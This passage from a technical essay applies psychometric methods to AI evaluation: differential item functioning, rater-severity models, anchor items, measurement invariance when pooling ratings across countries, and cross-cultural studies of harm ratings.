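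where $p$ and $f$ are the passes and fails of each group in band $s$, and $T$ is the number of systems in it. In this band, the formula gives $(30 \times 20/80)/(10 \times 20/80) = 3$.

ETS converts the ratio to its *delta* scale by taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by −2.35. The result here is −2.6, and the minus sign means that the prompt is harder for group B. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) describes how ETS sorts questions into three categories. Category A covers questions whose delta value is below 1.0 in absolute value or not significantly different from zero. Category C covers those whose absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0. Category B covers the rest.

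A delta of −2.6 is a large effect, but 80 systems are too few to put the prompt in category C. The 95% confidence interval, about −4.8 to −0.4, excludes zero but includes −1.0, so the prompt is in category B. Three more bands with identical results would halve the interval's width and move the prompt to C.

Matching separates DIF from a real difference between the groups. Suppose that in both groups, systems in a high band pass a prompt 75% of the time and systems in a low band pass it 25% of the time. If group A has 40 systems in the high band and 20 in the low band, and group B has the reverse, the overall pass rates are 58% for A and 42% for B. The odds ratio between the groups is 1 in each band, so there is no DIF.

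Winsteps' software manual page *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics* explains that narrow bands match test-takers more closely but leave more of them in bands where no odds ratio can be computed. Wide bands keep more test-takers, but one group may still be better than the other within a band. AI evaluations often have to use wide bands because there are so few systems to compare. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic and used only three bands. To decide how large a gap was suspicious, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which no prompt had DIF.

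Because the test pools the bands into one odds ratio, it can miss non-uniform DIF. Researchers can detect it with a logistic regression that predicts passing from the total score, the group, and the product of the two. The group's coefficient measures uniform DIF, and the product's coefficient measures non-uniform DIF.

Evaluators can also use the same tests on some datasets in which each rater gives each reply only one rating. If many people rate the same replies, evaluators can treat each rater as a test-taker and each reply as an item. To test a reply, they match raters from the two countries on how many of the other replies they called harmful, then check whether raters from one country are more likely to call that reply harmful. This can identify replies that raters in the two countries judge differently, but it can't show whether one country's raters are stricter about every reply,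 because the matching removes that difference.

An item can show DIF and still be fair. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than equally able men do. The question belongs in a licensing exam for nurses, who all need to know the answer, but not in a test of general knowledge. He also notes that a few geometry questions in an algebra test may show DIF because people are matched on total score, which mostly measures algebra. In a safety benchmark with many prompts about weapons and a few about copyright, the copyright prompts could show DIF for the same reason.

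### Adding raters to the equation

When people rate outputs, their severity affects the scores as well. The *many-facet Rasch model* handles this by giving each rater a parameter:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y_{nij} = k)}{P(Y_{nij} = k - 1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log odds that rater $j$ gives output $n$ a rating of $k$ instead of $k - 1$ on item $i$. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the output's latent value, $\delta_i$ is the item's difficulty, $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to move up from $k - 1$ to $k$. If the other three terms add up to .5, a rater with severity 0 has a 62% chance of choosing the higher of the two ratings, and a rater with severity 1 has a 38% chance.

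The word "severity" comes from exams, where severe markers give low marks. On a hatefulness scale, as Sachdeva and Boudol point out, a high $\alpha$ means the rater is reluctant to call something hateful. A content moderator most people would call strict therefore has a low $\alpha$.

The model can separate differences between raters from differences between replies only if the raters' assignments overlap. If one team rates the first thousand replies and another team rates the second thousand, a low average for one set could reflect milder replies or different raters. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) stress that the same raters must rate replies from different sets, even when each reply receives several ratings.

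### How the hate speech scale was built

In the Measuring Hate Speech project, Kennedy and colleagues began with a theory of what they wanted to measure. It had eight levels, in order: supportive speech, counterspeech, neutral remarks, bias, hostility, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. They then wrote ten items to cover that range: sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status, attack or defence, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, and an overall question about hate speech. The overall question had three answer options and the other nine items had five.

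A random sample of comments would have been mostly harmless, so the researchers oversampled comments that seemed likely to be hateful or supportive. Each annotator labelled 26 comments. Twenty were ordinary comments, each assigned to four people, and six came from a shared reference set covering the whole range. These overlaps connected all the annotators in one network, so the model could compare how severely two annotators rated even if they had no comments in common.

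Next, they fitted the many-facet model, used its fit statistics to remove annotators who gave poor-quality labels, and merged answer options that didn't work as increasing steps. Five items, including violence and genocide, were left with two options. The resulting scores had a reliability of .94, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness.

That figure shows that the scale orders comments consistently, but not that the items work the same way for different groups of annotators. The model has this assumption built in, because it gives each annotator a severity but gives each item a single difficulty for everyone. All the annotators were based in the United States, so their labels can't show whether the scale would work in another country.

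To test the assumption, researchers can add an interaction between the item and the rater's group $g$:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y_{nij} = k)}{P(Y_{nij} = k - 1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k - \mu_{ig}$$

If every $\mu$ is zero, the groups differ at most in overall severity. If $\mu$ is .7 for the humiliation item in country B, the odds that raters there move up a step on that item are half what their overall severity would predict. Replacing $\mu_{ig}$ with a term for each combination of rater and target tests whether a rater has a higher bar for comments about, say, one religion than another, which researchers call *differential rater functioning*. Sachdeva and Boudol used interactions of both kinds to examine language models that rate comments.

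The interactions only measure items relative to each other. Adding 0.5 to all of country B's $\mu$ values and subtracting 0.5 from the severity of all its raters leaves every prediction unchanged. If hatefulness is defined as what each country perceives, a higher average severity in B may be a real difference in perception.

Raters also differ in ways that a single severity value doesn't capture. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common versions of the model treat a rater's severity as the same for every subject and unaffected by the order of the ratings. Some raters also avoid the ends of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish allow for this by giving each rater their own $\tau$ values. They reanalysed data from an OpenAI study in which 15 people rated news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI systems. One rater stood out for using mainly the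 middle of the scale, and the ranking of the sources changed after adjustment.

Part of that change in ranking may come from differences between the scales rather than from correcting the raters. The researchers fitted a separate model for each source because there was too little information to estimate a joint one, and separately fitted models don't automatically share a zero point.

### What cancels in a pairwise choice

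Differences in rater severity don't always bias comparisons between groups, even without a model to adjust for them. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people scored 148 submissions from teams that worked with or without AI. The strictest rater gave an average of 3.05 and the mildest 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was close to zero. But each rater scored every submission, so the strict rater lowered all the teams' scores equally, and adjusting for severity didn't change the comparison between teams.

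A pairwise choice does this automatically. Suppose rater $j$ perceives the quality of reply 1 as $\theta_1 - \alpha_j$ and the quality of reply 2 as $\theta_2 - \alpha_j$. Under the *Bradley-Terry model*, the standard model for such choices, the chance of picking reply 1 depends on the difference:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\big((\theta_1 - \alpha_j) - (\theta_2 - \alpha_j)\big) = \sigma(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$$

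The severity cancels. As the Stanford AIMS Lab notes, this is the Rasch model with a second competitor in place of the item's difficulty.

A rater's severity cancels out of a pairwise choice only if it is the same for both replies. If a rater is stricter about medical advice, the extra strictness cancels when both replies give medical advice but not when only one does. Differences in discrimination also remain. If one group's choices follow $\sigma(s(\theta_1 - \theta_2))$ with $s = .5$, its members favour the same replies on average but by smaller margins.

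Different weights on attributes cause more trouble, because they can reverse the result. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be lists of the two replies' attributes, and let $w_g$ be the weights that group $g$ gives them. Then

$$P_g(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_m w_{gm}\,(x_{1m} - x_{2m})\Big)$$

and the weights stay in the equation. Say reply 1 is one unit more informative than reply 2 and one unit less warm, and everyone agrees on this.

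| | Weight on information | Weight on warmth | Difference in perceived quality | Share choosing reply 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | .4 | .6 | 65% |
| Country B | .4 | 1 | −.6 | 35% |

Pooling equal numbers of choices from each country gives 50%, so the replies look equally good even though neither country is indifferent.

Whether this is a failure of invariance depends on what the evaluators asked. If they asked which reply people prefer, the countries have different preferences and the data record them correctly. If they asked which reply is more *helpful*, and by that meant more informative, many people in B were answering a different question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends looking for such problems with DIF analysis, factor analysis across groups, or interviews about how annotators interpret the criteria. Ordinary preference data have only one item,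 so the statistical tests would usually need extra questions, such as which reply is more informative and which is warmer.

Pairwise choices also lose information when the severity with which people judge replies cancels out of the comparison. If people in B find both replies unacceptable and people in A find both fine, their choices can still be identical. A developer who needs to know whether a reply is safe enough to release still has to ask for a rating.

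### Choosing anchor items

All of these tests need a reference that stays the same across groups. In IRT, researchers usually put the groups on a common scale using *anchor items*, which they assume work identically in every group. The Mantel-Haenszel test uses the total score as its reference. If the anchors have DIF, the test can flag the wrong items.

Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five Rasch items. Three work the same way in both groups, and the other two are .6 and .8 logits easier for group B. An analyst who doesn't know this picks the fifth item as the anchor:

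| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Shift in B's latent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True DIF | 0 | 0 | 0 | .6 | .8 | 0 |
| DIF with item 5 as anchor | −.8 | −.8 | −.8 | −.2 | 0 | +.8 |

The worst item now looks unbiased, the three sound items look biased against group B, and B's latent average is .8 too high. Both rows predict exactly the same answers, so more data wouldn't help choose between them. The differences *between* items are also the same in both rows. For example, item 4 is .6 logits easier for B relative to item 1 in each row. But as with the refusal question in the factor model, the data can't show which item is biased.

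Researchers therefore often use the data to choose the anchors. ETS runs a preliminary DIF analysis, removes the suspect questions from the total score, and matches people again on the score from the remaining questions. This is circular because the total score determines which questions look suspect, and removing those questions changes the total score. Repeating the process until the results stop changing doesn't prove that the remaining questions are sound.

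Another approach is to choose the scale that minimizes total DIF. In the table, the absolute values add up to 1.4 in the first row and 2.6 in the second, so this rule correctly picks the first. But if item 3 were also .6 logits easier for group B, the true DIF would total 2.0, and shifting the scale by .6 would reduce it to 1.4. The rule would then wrongly treat items 3 and 4 as free of DIF and flag items 1 and 2. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) notes that related methods, which select anchors by shrinking small DIF effects to zero, implicitly assume that many items have no DIF. That may be a poor assumption for a benchmark if the same translator made the same mistake throughout.

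Dhar and colleagues faced this problem when they compared translated benchmarks. As anchors, they used the quarter of questions whose difficulty *rank* varied least across languages. A stable rank doesn't guarantee a stable difficulty, since a translation that made every question one logit harder would leave the ranks unchanged. The researchers tested only difficulty for DIF, partly because discriminations varied too much between languages for them to find a stable set of anchors.

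Choosing anchors and testing items on the same answers makes the usual significance tests unreliable, because those tests assume the anchors were fixed in advance. Evaluators can instead choose anchors with half the raters or systems and test the items with the other half. Splitting the data does not help with a bias that most items share. Evaluators then need evidence from outside the scores to trust their anchors, such as translation checks by bilingual reviewers or interviews in which raters explain how they understood the questions. They can also repeat the analysis with several plausible sets of anchors. If the gap between two countries is large with one set and absent with another, they should report both results.

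## How a pooled score can hide that groups judged different things

Evaluators need these tests even if they only want to rank AI systems and publish one score per system, averaged across all raters. Averaging implicitly compares the groups, because it treats a point from a rater in one country as equal to a point from a rater in another. If the two points mean different things, the ranking can be wrong.

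### Two meanings of "helpful"

Suppose equal numbers of people in countries A and B rate the helpfulness of two chatbots from 1 to 10. Chatbot P gives detailed answers in a cold tone, and chatbot Q gives warm answers with little information. People in A take "helpful" to mean informative, and people in B take it to mean supportive.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 8 | 4 |
| Country B | 4 | 8 |
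| Pooled | 6 | 6 |

The pooled scores show the chatbots as equally helpful, though neither country rated them that way. A third chatbot that both countries rate 6 would join the tie, even though the countries agree about it and disagree about the other two. Adding more raters in the same proportions would only make the evaluators more confident in the tie. The result also depends on how many raters are recruited from each country. If 60% came from A, P would win by 6.4 to 5.6, and if 40% did, Q would win by the same margin.

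This is a configural failure. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that in such failures, either the groups' answers reflect different constructs or the same construct shows up in different items. Researchers can't compare the scale scores in either case. Ghafouri and colleagues give "actionable" as another possible reading of "helpful", and argue that disagreement of this kind isn't a difference in preferences. People in A and B might agree completely that P is more informative and Q more supportive. They may also differ in how much they value information and support, but the rating form didn't measure that.

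### A ranking that depends on who rated what

When the refusal question's intercept is .8 higher in country B, the expected average answer to the four harm questions is $1 + .85\eta$ in A and $1.2 + .85\eta$ in B. People in both countries perceive a harm of 2.0 in system P's replies and 1.9 in system Q's. But P gets 80% of its ratings from A, and Q gets 80% from B, perhaps because the developers launched them in different markets.

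| | Latent harm | Average in A | Average in B | Pooled, unequal mixes | Pooled, half from each country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 2.0 | 2.700 | 2.900 | 2.740 | 2.800 |
| System Q | 1.9 | 2.615 | 2.815 | 2.775 | 2.715 |

Raters in both countries give P the higher harm score, yet Q looks worse in the pooled results. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Each rating from B includes an extra .2 points, and Q's share of ratings from B is 60 percentage points higher than P's, which adds .12 to Q's score relative to P's. The real difference between the systems is only .085. The order reverses whenever Q's share of ratings from B exceeds P's by more than 42.5 percentage points.

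Evaluators can prevent the reversal without a statistical model by giving both systems the same mix of raters. Whatever the mix, P then scores .085 higher, which is the correct difference.

Equal mixes don't make the countries comparable, though. B's average is still .2 higher than A's for each system, but it would be wrong to conclude that people in B perceive more harm. Whether a system passes can also still depend on the mix. If a system fails when its harm score is above 2.75, both systems pass with raters only from A, both fail with raters only from B, and only Q passes with half from each.

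Steinmetz (2013), in *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups*, found in simulations that unequal intercepts substantially distorted the gap between two groups' composite scores, while unequal loadings had only small effects. As with the refusal question, though, the effect of unequal loadings depends on the groups' latent averages.

*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) simulated questionnaires in which four items worked identically in two groups and four had shifted thresholds. Plain averages and a model that held all eight items equal across groups both mixed the shifts into the estimated difference between the groups. A model that held only the four sound items equal came closest to the true difference in nearly all conditions, but the researchers already knew which items were sound, and analysts working with real data don't.

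### Weights that nobody chose

Unequal loadings can change the ranking of systems even when every system has the same mix of raters. Suppose one latent unit of improvement raises helpfulness ratings by 1 point in country A but only half a point in country B. Raters in A perceive P as 1 unit better than Q, and raters in B perceive Q as 1.5 units better than P. P is therefore rated 1 point higher in A, and Q is rated .75 points higher in B. With equal numbers of raters, P wins by .125 points on average. If a latent unit counted equally in both countries, Q would win by .25.

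The evaluators gave every rater one vote, but a unit of perceived quality in A counted twice as much as a unit in B. In general, if group $g$ supplies a share $s_g$ of the ratings and has an average loading of $\lambda_g$, its effective weight is

$$w_g = \frac{s_g\lambda_g}{\sum_h s_h\lambda_h}$$

Country A's weight is $.5/(.5 + .25)$, or two thirds. The weights are distorted less when only one question's loading differs between countries. In the four-question example where the refusal question's loading was 1.4 in B and .7 in A, the average loadings are 1.025 in B and .85 in A, so B gets 55% of the weight.

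*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that if developers train a reward model on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors, the resulting AI system optimises an implicit aggregation rule instead of society's preferences. Unequal loadings would create implicit weights even if the contractors were representative.

Some evidence suggests that individual raters differ in this way. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) studied PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored AI replies from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 raters, Raj fitted a line that converts a reward model's score into the rater's own score, then moved it partway towards the average line. This reduced the prediction error by 8.6% compared with one line for everybody. It didn't change how often the predictions picked the reply a rater preferred, because stretching or shifting one person's scores doesn't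 change their order. Stretching or shifting does affect the total when evaluators add up scores from many people.

These results don't show that countries differ in their loadings. Most of the improvement came from the raters' baselines, which cancel out when all systems have the same raters. A steep line can also mean that the reward model predicts that person's tastes well. The differences also had little to do with demographics. Of the six background features Raj checked, including region and education, only gender had a clear association with the fitted lines, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in baselines.

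Pairwise choices have the same problem when one group's discrimination is lower. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calculates that halving discrimination turns an annotator who picks the better option 90% of the time into one who picks it 75% of the time. Suppose people in group A choose reply 1 in 90% of cases. People in group B prefer reply 2 just as strongly but have half the discrimination, so they choose it in 75% of cases. Pooling equal numbers of choices from each group gives reply 1 a win rate of 57.5%, even though the groups' opposite preferences are equally strong.

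### Comparing strength of preference between people

The phrase "by the same amount" is hard to justify in that example. People in B might instead choose as carefully as people in A but care half as much about the difference between the replies, and their choices would look the same either way.

Ratings on several questions don't settle this either, because the metric test misses differences that multiply every loading by the same factor. Klößner and Klopp (2017), in *Metric Measurement Invariance of Latent Variables*, simulated two groups of 500 people answering six questions, where every loading in one group was 4/7 of the loading in the other. The test detected a difference in 57 of 1,000 samples, compared with 55 when the loadings were equal. They conclude that researchers need non-statistical reasons to decide whether the second group has smaller loadings or its members differ less in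 the latent variable.

Economists call this the problem of *interpersonal comparisons of utility*, or how to tell whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) summarises the classic results. Kenneth Arrow assumed that a society knows only how each person ranks the options, with no comparisons between people. He showed that if there are at least three options, no rule for combining the rankings can satisfy three conditions at once: it follows unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options without regard to the others, and it doesn't make one person a dictator. Amartya Sen showed that this result changes once some comparisons between people are allowed. John Harsanyi derived a rule that takes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, where the weights reflect the comparisons between people.

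An average rating is a weighted sum, so it requires a comparison between people. Unless evaluators choose that comparison deliberately, the loadings determine it by default. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) calls it naive to add up people's reward functions, which describe numerically what they want. Observers can't distinguish a person's reward function from the same function multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, and there is no universal scale for choosing between them. AI researchers sometimes assume that preferences are comparable anyway. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) trains a reward model to predict how much each person would agree with a proposed consensus, then combines the predictions. It explicitly treats preferences as comparable between participants "for simplicity".

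*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) requires a common unit for comparing people's utilities. For example, if $t$ extra units of some good raise everyone's utility by exactly $t$, that good can serve as the unit. But there may be several possible units, and each can lead to a different ranking of the options, so choosing between them takes an economic or moral argument. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that their unit measures how strongly people feel.

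Anchor items play a similar role in measurement. When evaluators assume that the injury question works identically in A and B, they set a common unit for perceived harm, which determines how much each country counts in the total.

The way preferences are scaled before averaging can change which policy scores higher, even when stakeholders' answers stay the same. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder's preferences about transplant policy as a list of weights. Before averaging the lists, it scales each one so that the squared weights add up to one, and it mentions that researchers could make the weights themselves add up to one instead. If one stakeholder cares only about survival and another cares equally about survival and waiting times, the average weights for survival and waiting times are .85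 and .35 under the squared rule, but .75 and .25 under the plain one. A policy that improves waiting times by 2.7 units would then beat a policy that improves survival by 1 unit under the squared rule (.95 against .85), but lose to it under the plain one (.68 against .75).

### What each level of invariance permits

*Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (2025) uses the rule that a statement is meaningful if it stays true under every rescaling the scale allows. Comparing two averages is meaningful if the only rescalings allowed are multiplying all scores by the same positive number and shifting them all by the same amount.

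At the configural level of invariance, each group can have its own multiplier and shift. At the metric level, the groups share a multiplier, and at the scalar level they also share a shift.

| What holds | Ranking P and Q within group A | Comparing the gap between P and Q across groups | Comparing group averages | Pooling groups to rank systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not even configural | Yes, on A's own construct | No | No | No, the scores mix different constructs |
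| Configural | Yes | No | No | No, the loadings set the groups' weights |
| Metric | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with the same rater mix for every system |
| Scalar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but keep the mix the same if the groups really perceive the systems differently |

These entries agree with the review *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023), according to which researchers can compare associations across groups once metric invariance holds. The gap between two systems counts as an association because it measures how perceived quality changes from one system to the other. The table describes what follows if a level of invariance truly holds, and passing the tests doesn't guarantee that it does.

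Even under scalar invariance, evaluators can't assume that the same individual score reflects the same latent value in two groups. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) shows that this assumption also requires equal latent averages and equally reliable scores. A score always contains some error, so the best estimate of a person's latent value lies between their score and their group's average. If group B's latent average is one unit higher than group A's and the reliability is .8 in both, someone in B has an expected latent value .2 units higher than someone in A with the same total score.

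### When pooling is harmless

Pooling can rank systems correctly even without invariance. If every group rates P above Q, and both systems have the same mix of raters, P gets the higher pooled score whatever the intercepts and loadings are. This holds even if the groups understand "helpful" differently, because P is then better in every sense they had in mind. The size of P's lead still has no clear meaning. Evaluators can check for this agreement by ranking the systems within each group before pooling the scores.

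A failure of invariance can also be too small to matter. *Measurement invariance across chronic conditions* measured how much faulty items in a health education questionnaire distorted the differences between groups' composite scores. Two scales each had one faulty item when comparing men and women, with effect sizes of only .13 and .09. On one of those scales, however, the effect sizes ranged from .24 to .32 when comparing orthopaedic patients with four other patient groups. It can therefore be safe to pool a questionnaire's scores across one division of the population but not another.

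Some researchers test for invariance before pooling groups. *Illegitimate work tasks*, a study of a Swedish questionnaire about pointless or unreasonable duties, tested whether nurses and teachers could be combined into one group. The loadings matched across the two professions, but not all the intercepts did. The researchers let one question about correcting other people's mistakes have a different intercept in each profession, found that the other questions fitted, and pooled the samples. This adjustment keeps that question from biasing the model's estimates of the latent averages, but a plain average of the answers still includes the shifted question. Steinmetz concluded that comparing plain averages requires full invariance.

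## Harm ratings: do rater groups use the scale in the same way?

Studies of harm ratings mostly compare groups' averages, or the share of raters who call something unsafe, without testing whether those figures are comparable between groups. Several still contain clues about why groups differ, and some are hard to explain only by one group rating more strictly than another.

### One shift per cultural zone

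Saakyan and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using eight datasets that cover chatbot conversations, AI-generated images, online comments and short descriptions of harmful content. They grouped raters by culture using the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on two axes, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression values. Countries close together on the map form zones, such as Latin America or the Confucian countries. The map is based on the World Values Survey, and researchers dispute whether that survey is itself invariant across countries.

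Their basic model for ratings on a scale is

$$R_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the rating that rater $i$ gives item $j$, $u_i$ is the rater's baseline and $v_j$ is the item's baseline. Yes-or-no labels get a logistic version. The researchers added terms for age, gender and, where they had it, ethnicity. Then they added one constant for each cultural zone and checked whether the fit improved by more than chance would explain.

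It did in six of the eight datasets. Accounting for zones also reduced the unexplained variance between raters by 4.6% on average. The reduction was 18.5% in CulturalFrames, a set of stereotype ratings, and averaged 2.7% in the other seven datasets. Raters from each culture in CulturalFrames judged their own set of images, so a zone's constant may reflect the images as well as the people. The chatbot dataset PRISM has a similar problem because each person rated their own conversations. In the other four of the six datasets, people from different countries rated the same material, and the reductions ranged from 1.1% to 6.5%.

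These effects are real but small. In D3, a dataset of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries, differences between raters account for about a fifth of the variance in ratings, and the zones explain about 5% of that fifth, or 1% of the total. D3 was the only dataset in which the effects of age and gender clearly differed between zones.

The bigger limitation is that a zone's constant could reflect either scale use or perceived harm. It shifts all the zone's ratings by the same amount, and even a full invariance test can't separate these two explanations for a uniform shift. Saakyan and colleagues didn't include a term for each combination of zone and item, which would have tested for differential functioning.

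### Items that only one group calls unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues also looked at individual items, this time dividing raters by the four quadrants of the map. For each item, they estimated the probability $H_q$ that most people in quadrant $q$ would call it unsafe. They then calculated the probability that this quadrant would be alone in doing so:

$$S_q = H_q \prod_{r \neq q} (1 - H_r)$$

An item counts as *culturally sensitive* if $S_q$ is above .5 for one quadrant. For example, one D3 comment attacks the Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it harmful, but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. With those two quadrants alone, $H$ is .002 for the first and .98 for the second, and $S$ is .98.

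In the four large datasets that allowed the comparison, between 10.9% and 13.9% of items were sensitive. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that a rater pool without cultural diversity would mark roughly 10% of items as safe when one quadrant finds them unsafe. With a stricter cut-off of .7, the average share falls to 3.4%.

Some of these flags will be due to chance. If five of eight raters in one quadrant call an item unsafe and three of eight in another do, $S$ is .56 and the item is flagged. Even if exactly half the people in each of two populations would call an item unsafe, the rule flags it 26% of the time with eight raters from each. If the share is 30% in both populations, the rule flags the item 9% of the time. The stricter cut-off reduces the 26% to 7%. Eight raters per quadrant is realistic for D3, which has about 30 ratings per comment spread over as many as four quadrants.

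A uniform shift also produces flags, even with unlimited raters. CREHate is a set of toxicity labels from five English-speaking countries. In its basic model, the items' baselines average −0.41 logits with a standard deviation of 2.07. If one group were half a logit more inclined to call *every* comment unsafe, and the groups didn't disagree about any particular comment, the shift would carry about 10% of the comments over the halfway mark in one group only. The quadrants explain only about 2% of the variance between CREHate's raters, which suggests that the real shifts are well below half a logit. This mechanism therefore probably accounts for only part of the 11% found there.

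The pattern of flags fits this kind of shift. The middle column gives the share of items that most people in the quadrant would probably call unsafe, based on the about 65% of items that the researchers later used to train classifiers.

| Dataset | Quadrant | Items unsafe to most | Items flagged by this quadrant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | Secular, self-expression (United States) | 12.9% | 23 |
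| | Traditional, survival (India) | 22.6% | 107 |
| D3 | Secular, self-expression | 48.3% | 126 |
| | Secular, survival | 36.9% | 12 |
| | Traditional, survival | 59.8% | 289 |
| | Traditional, self-expression | 51.3% | 58 |
| CREHate | Secular, self-expression | 44.4% | 33 |
| | Secular, survival | 49.5% | 92 |
| | Traditional, self-expression | 42.1% | 49 |

In each dataset, the quadrant that calls the most items unsafe also supplies the most flags. Either a lower bar for saying "unsafe" or a real perception of more harm would produce this pattern. But a stricter standard in India can't explain the 23 conversations that only the American raters in DICES-990 found unsafe, and with about 26 ratings per country, chance is a less likely explanation than in D3. At least some of the disagreement in DICES-990 is probably about the content of particular conversations.

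Saakyan and colleagues warn that developers who always side with the rater group that says "unsafe" may make their systems refuse too much. If that group uses the word more readily but doesn't see more harm, the extra refusals wouldn't help even that group.

Because collecting ratings from many cultures is expensive, the researchers also tested whether language models could supply some of them. They fine-tuned two small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, and prompted two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to predict each quadrant's majority verdict. The models beat a rule of always answering "unsafe" on DICES-990 and CREHate, but on D3 they did no better than the rule for two of the four quadrants. None of the four models was a frontier system, so the result is weak evidence about what the strongest models could do.

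A second test was limited to triage, which means picking out the items that most need a diverse panel. The fine-tuned models had to distinguish D3's 485 culturally sensitive comments from 485 that every quadrant found safe. Gemma reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of .72, and DeBERTa reached .71. Flagging every comment would have scored .67, and only Gemma's score was statistically significantly higher than that. Models trained on D3 also failed to pick out sensitive items in the other two datasets. The researchers recommend such classifiers when budgets are tight, but they improve only slightly on having none. Part of the difficulty may be that some comments were flagged by chance, which no classifier can learn to predict.

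### Harm to you and harm to others

Asking raters a second question about the same item can tell researchers more than adding a second group of raters. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 prompts and the images that AI systems generated from them. The study recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the image and once for how harmful they thought other people would find it. Saakyan and colleagues used only the first question.

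If women simply picked higher points on the scale than men, the gap between them should be about the same on both questions. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, an earlier report on the same ratings, give the averages, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
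| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latine | 0.90 | 1.32 |

The gap between women and men shrinks from .23 on the first question to .09 on the second, and the gap between Black and White raters shrinks from .43 to .20. Black raters give clearly higher ratings than South Asian raters on the first question and similar ratings on the second. A single shift in scale use can't produce this pattern. The clustering of personal ratings at the bottom of the scale can't explain it either, because clustering reduces differences and should have made the gaps on the first question smaller.

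So at least part of these gaps reflects personal reactions to the images. Other gaps could still come from differences in how groups use the scale. For example, the gap between Latine and White raters changes little, from .13 on the first question to .17 on the second. Small changes like that one may also be due to chance, because each ethnic group has only about 125 raters and the averages are given without margins of error.

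The second question is a shaky anchor because raters may not all have the same "other people" in mind. People often imagine that others resemble them, and a Black rater may think first of other Black viewers. If all the raters did have the same people in mind, any gap that remains would measure scale use, which would then account for about 40% of the gap between women and men, and just under half of the gap between Black and White raters.

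Alternatively, white women may have interpreted the question differently from other raters. In their written comments, they often justified their harm ratings by the effect an image might have on someone else. If they did this when the question was about themselves, their ratings measured a different construct from everyone else's. The evidence is weak, because only 8.4% of ratings came with a comment and the researchers used a language model to summarise the comments.

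DIVE's images aren't typical either. Rastogi and colleagues chose images on which earlier raters had split as evenly as possible, which makes disagreement easier to study but puts many items near the cut-off. DIVE also has the highest share of culturally sensitive items in Saakyan and colleagues' comparison.

### Do higher scores mean worse violations?

Two groups can have the same average rating and still use the scale differently. For example, the images one group rates 3 might be clearly worse than those it rates 2, while the other group's ratings don't separate images as clearly. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) developed two measures of what they call *responsiveness* to severity.

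The researchers assume that each item has a true severity $V$, which rater $j$ perceives as $f_j(V)$, where $f_j$ can differ between raters. The more severe an item seems to a rater, the more likely the rater is to give it a high score. Since nobody can observe $V$, the researchers replace it with a reference that sorts items into safe and unsafe. This reference is either the verdict of trained raters who follow written guidelines or the judgement of the crowd, excluding the group under study.

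*Monotonic precision area* measures whether each step up the scale marks a real increase. Let $p_s$ be the share of items with score $s$ that the reference calls unsafe. For each score, the researchers calculate

$$Y(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{s-1} \Big( p_s - \max_{j \leq i} p_j \Big)$$

then add up the results and divide by the largest possible total, which is 6 on a five-point scale. Suppose that for scores 0 to 4, group A's shares are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The values of $Y$ are 0, .2, .6, 1.2 and 2.0, and the measure is 4.0/6, or .67. Group B's shares are 10%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 90%, so its scores of 1, 2 and 3 all mean the same thing. Its measure is .53.

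*Weighted recall area* measures how well a group separates safe items from unsafe ones:

$$\sum_s P(S < s \mid \text{safe}) \, P(S = s \mid \text{unsafe})$$

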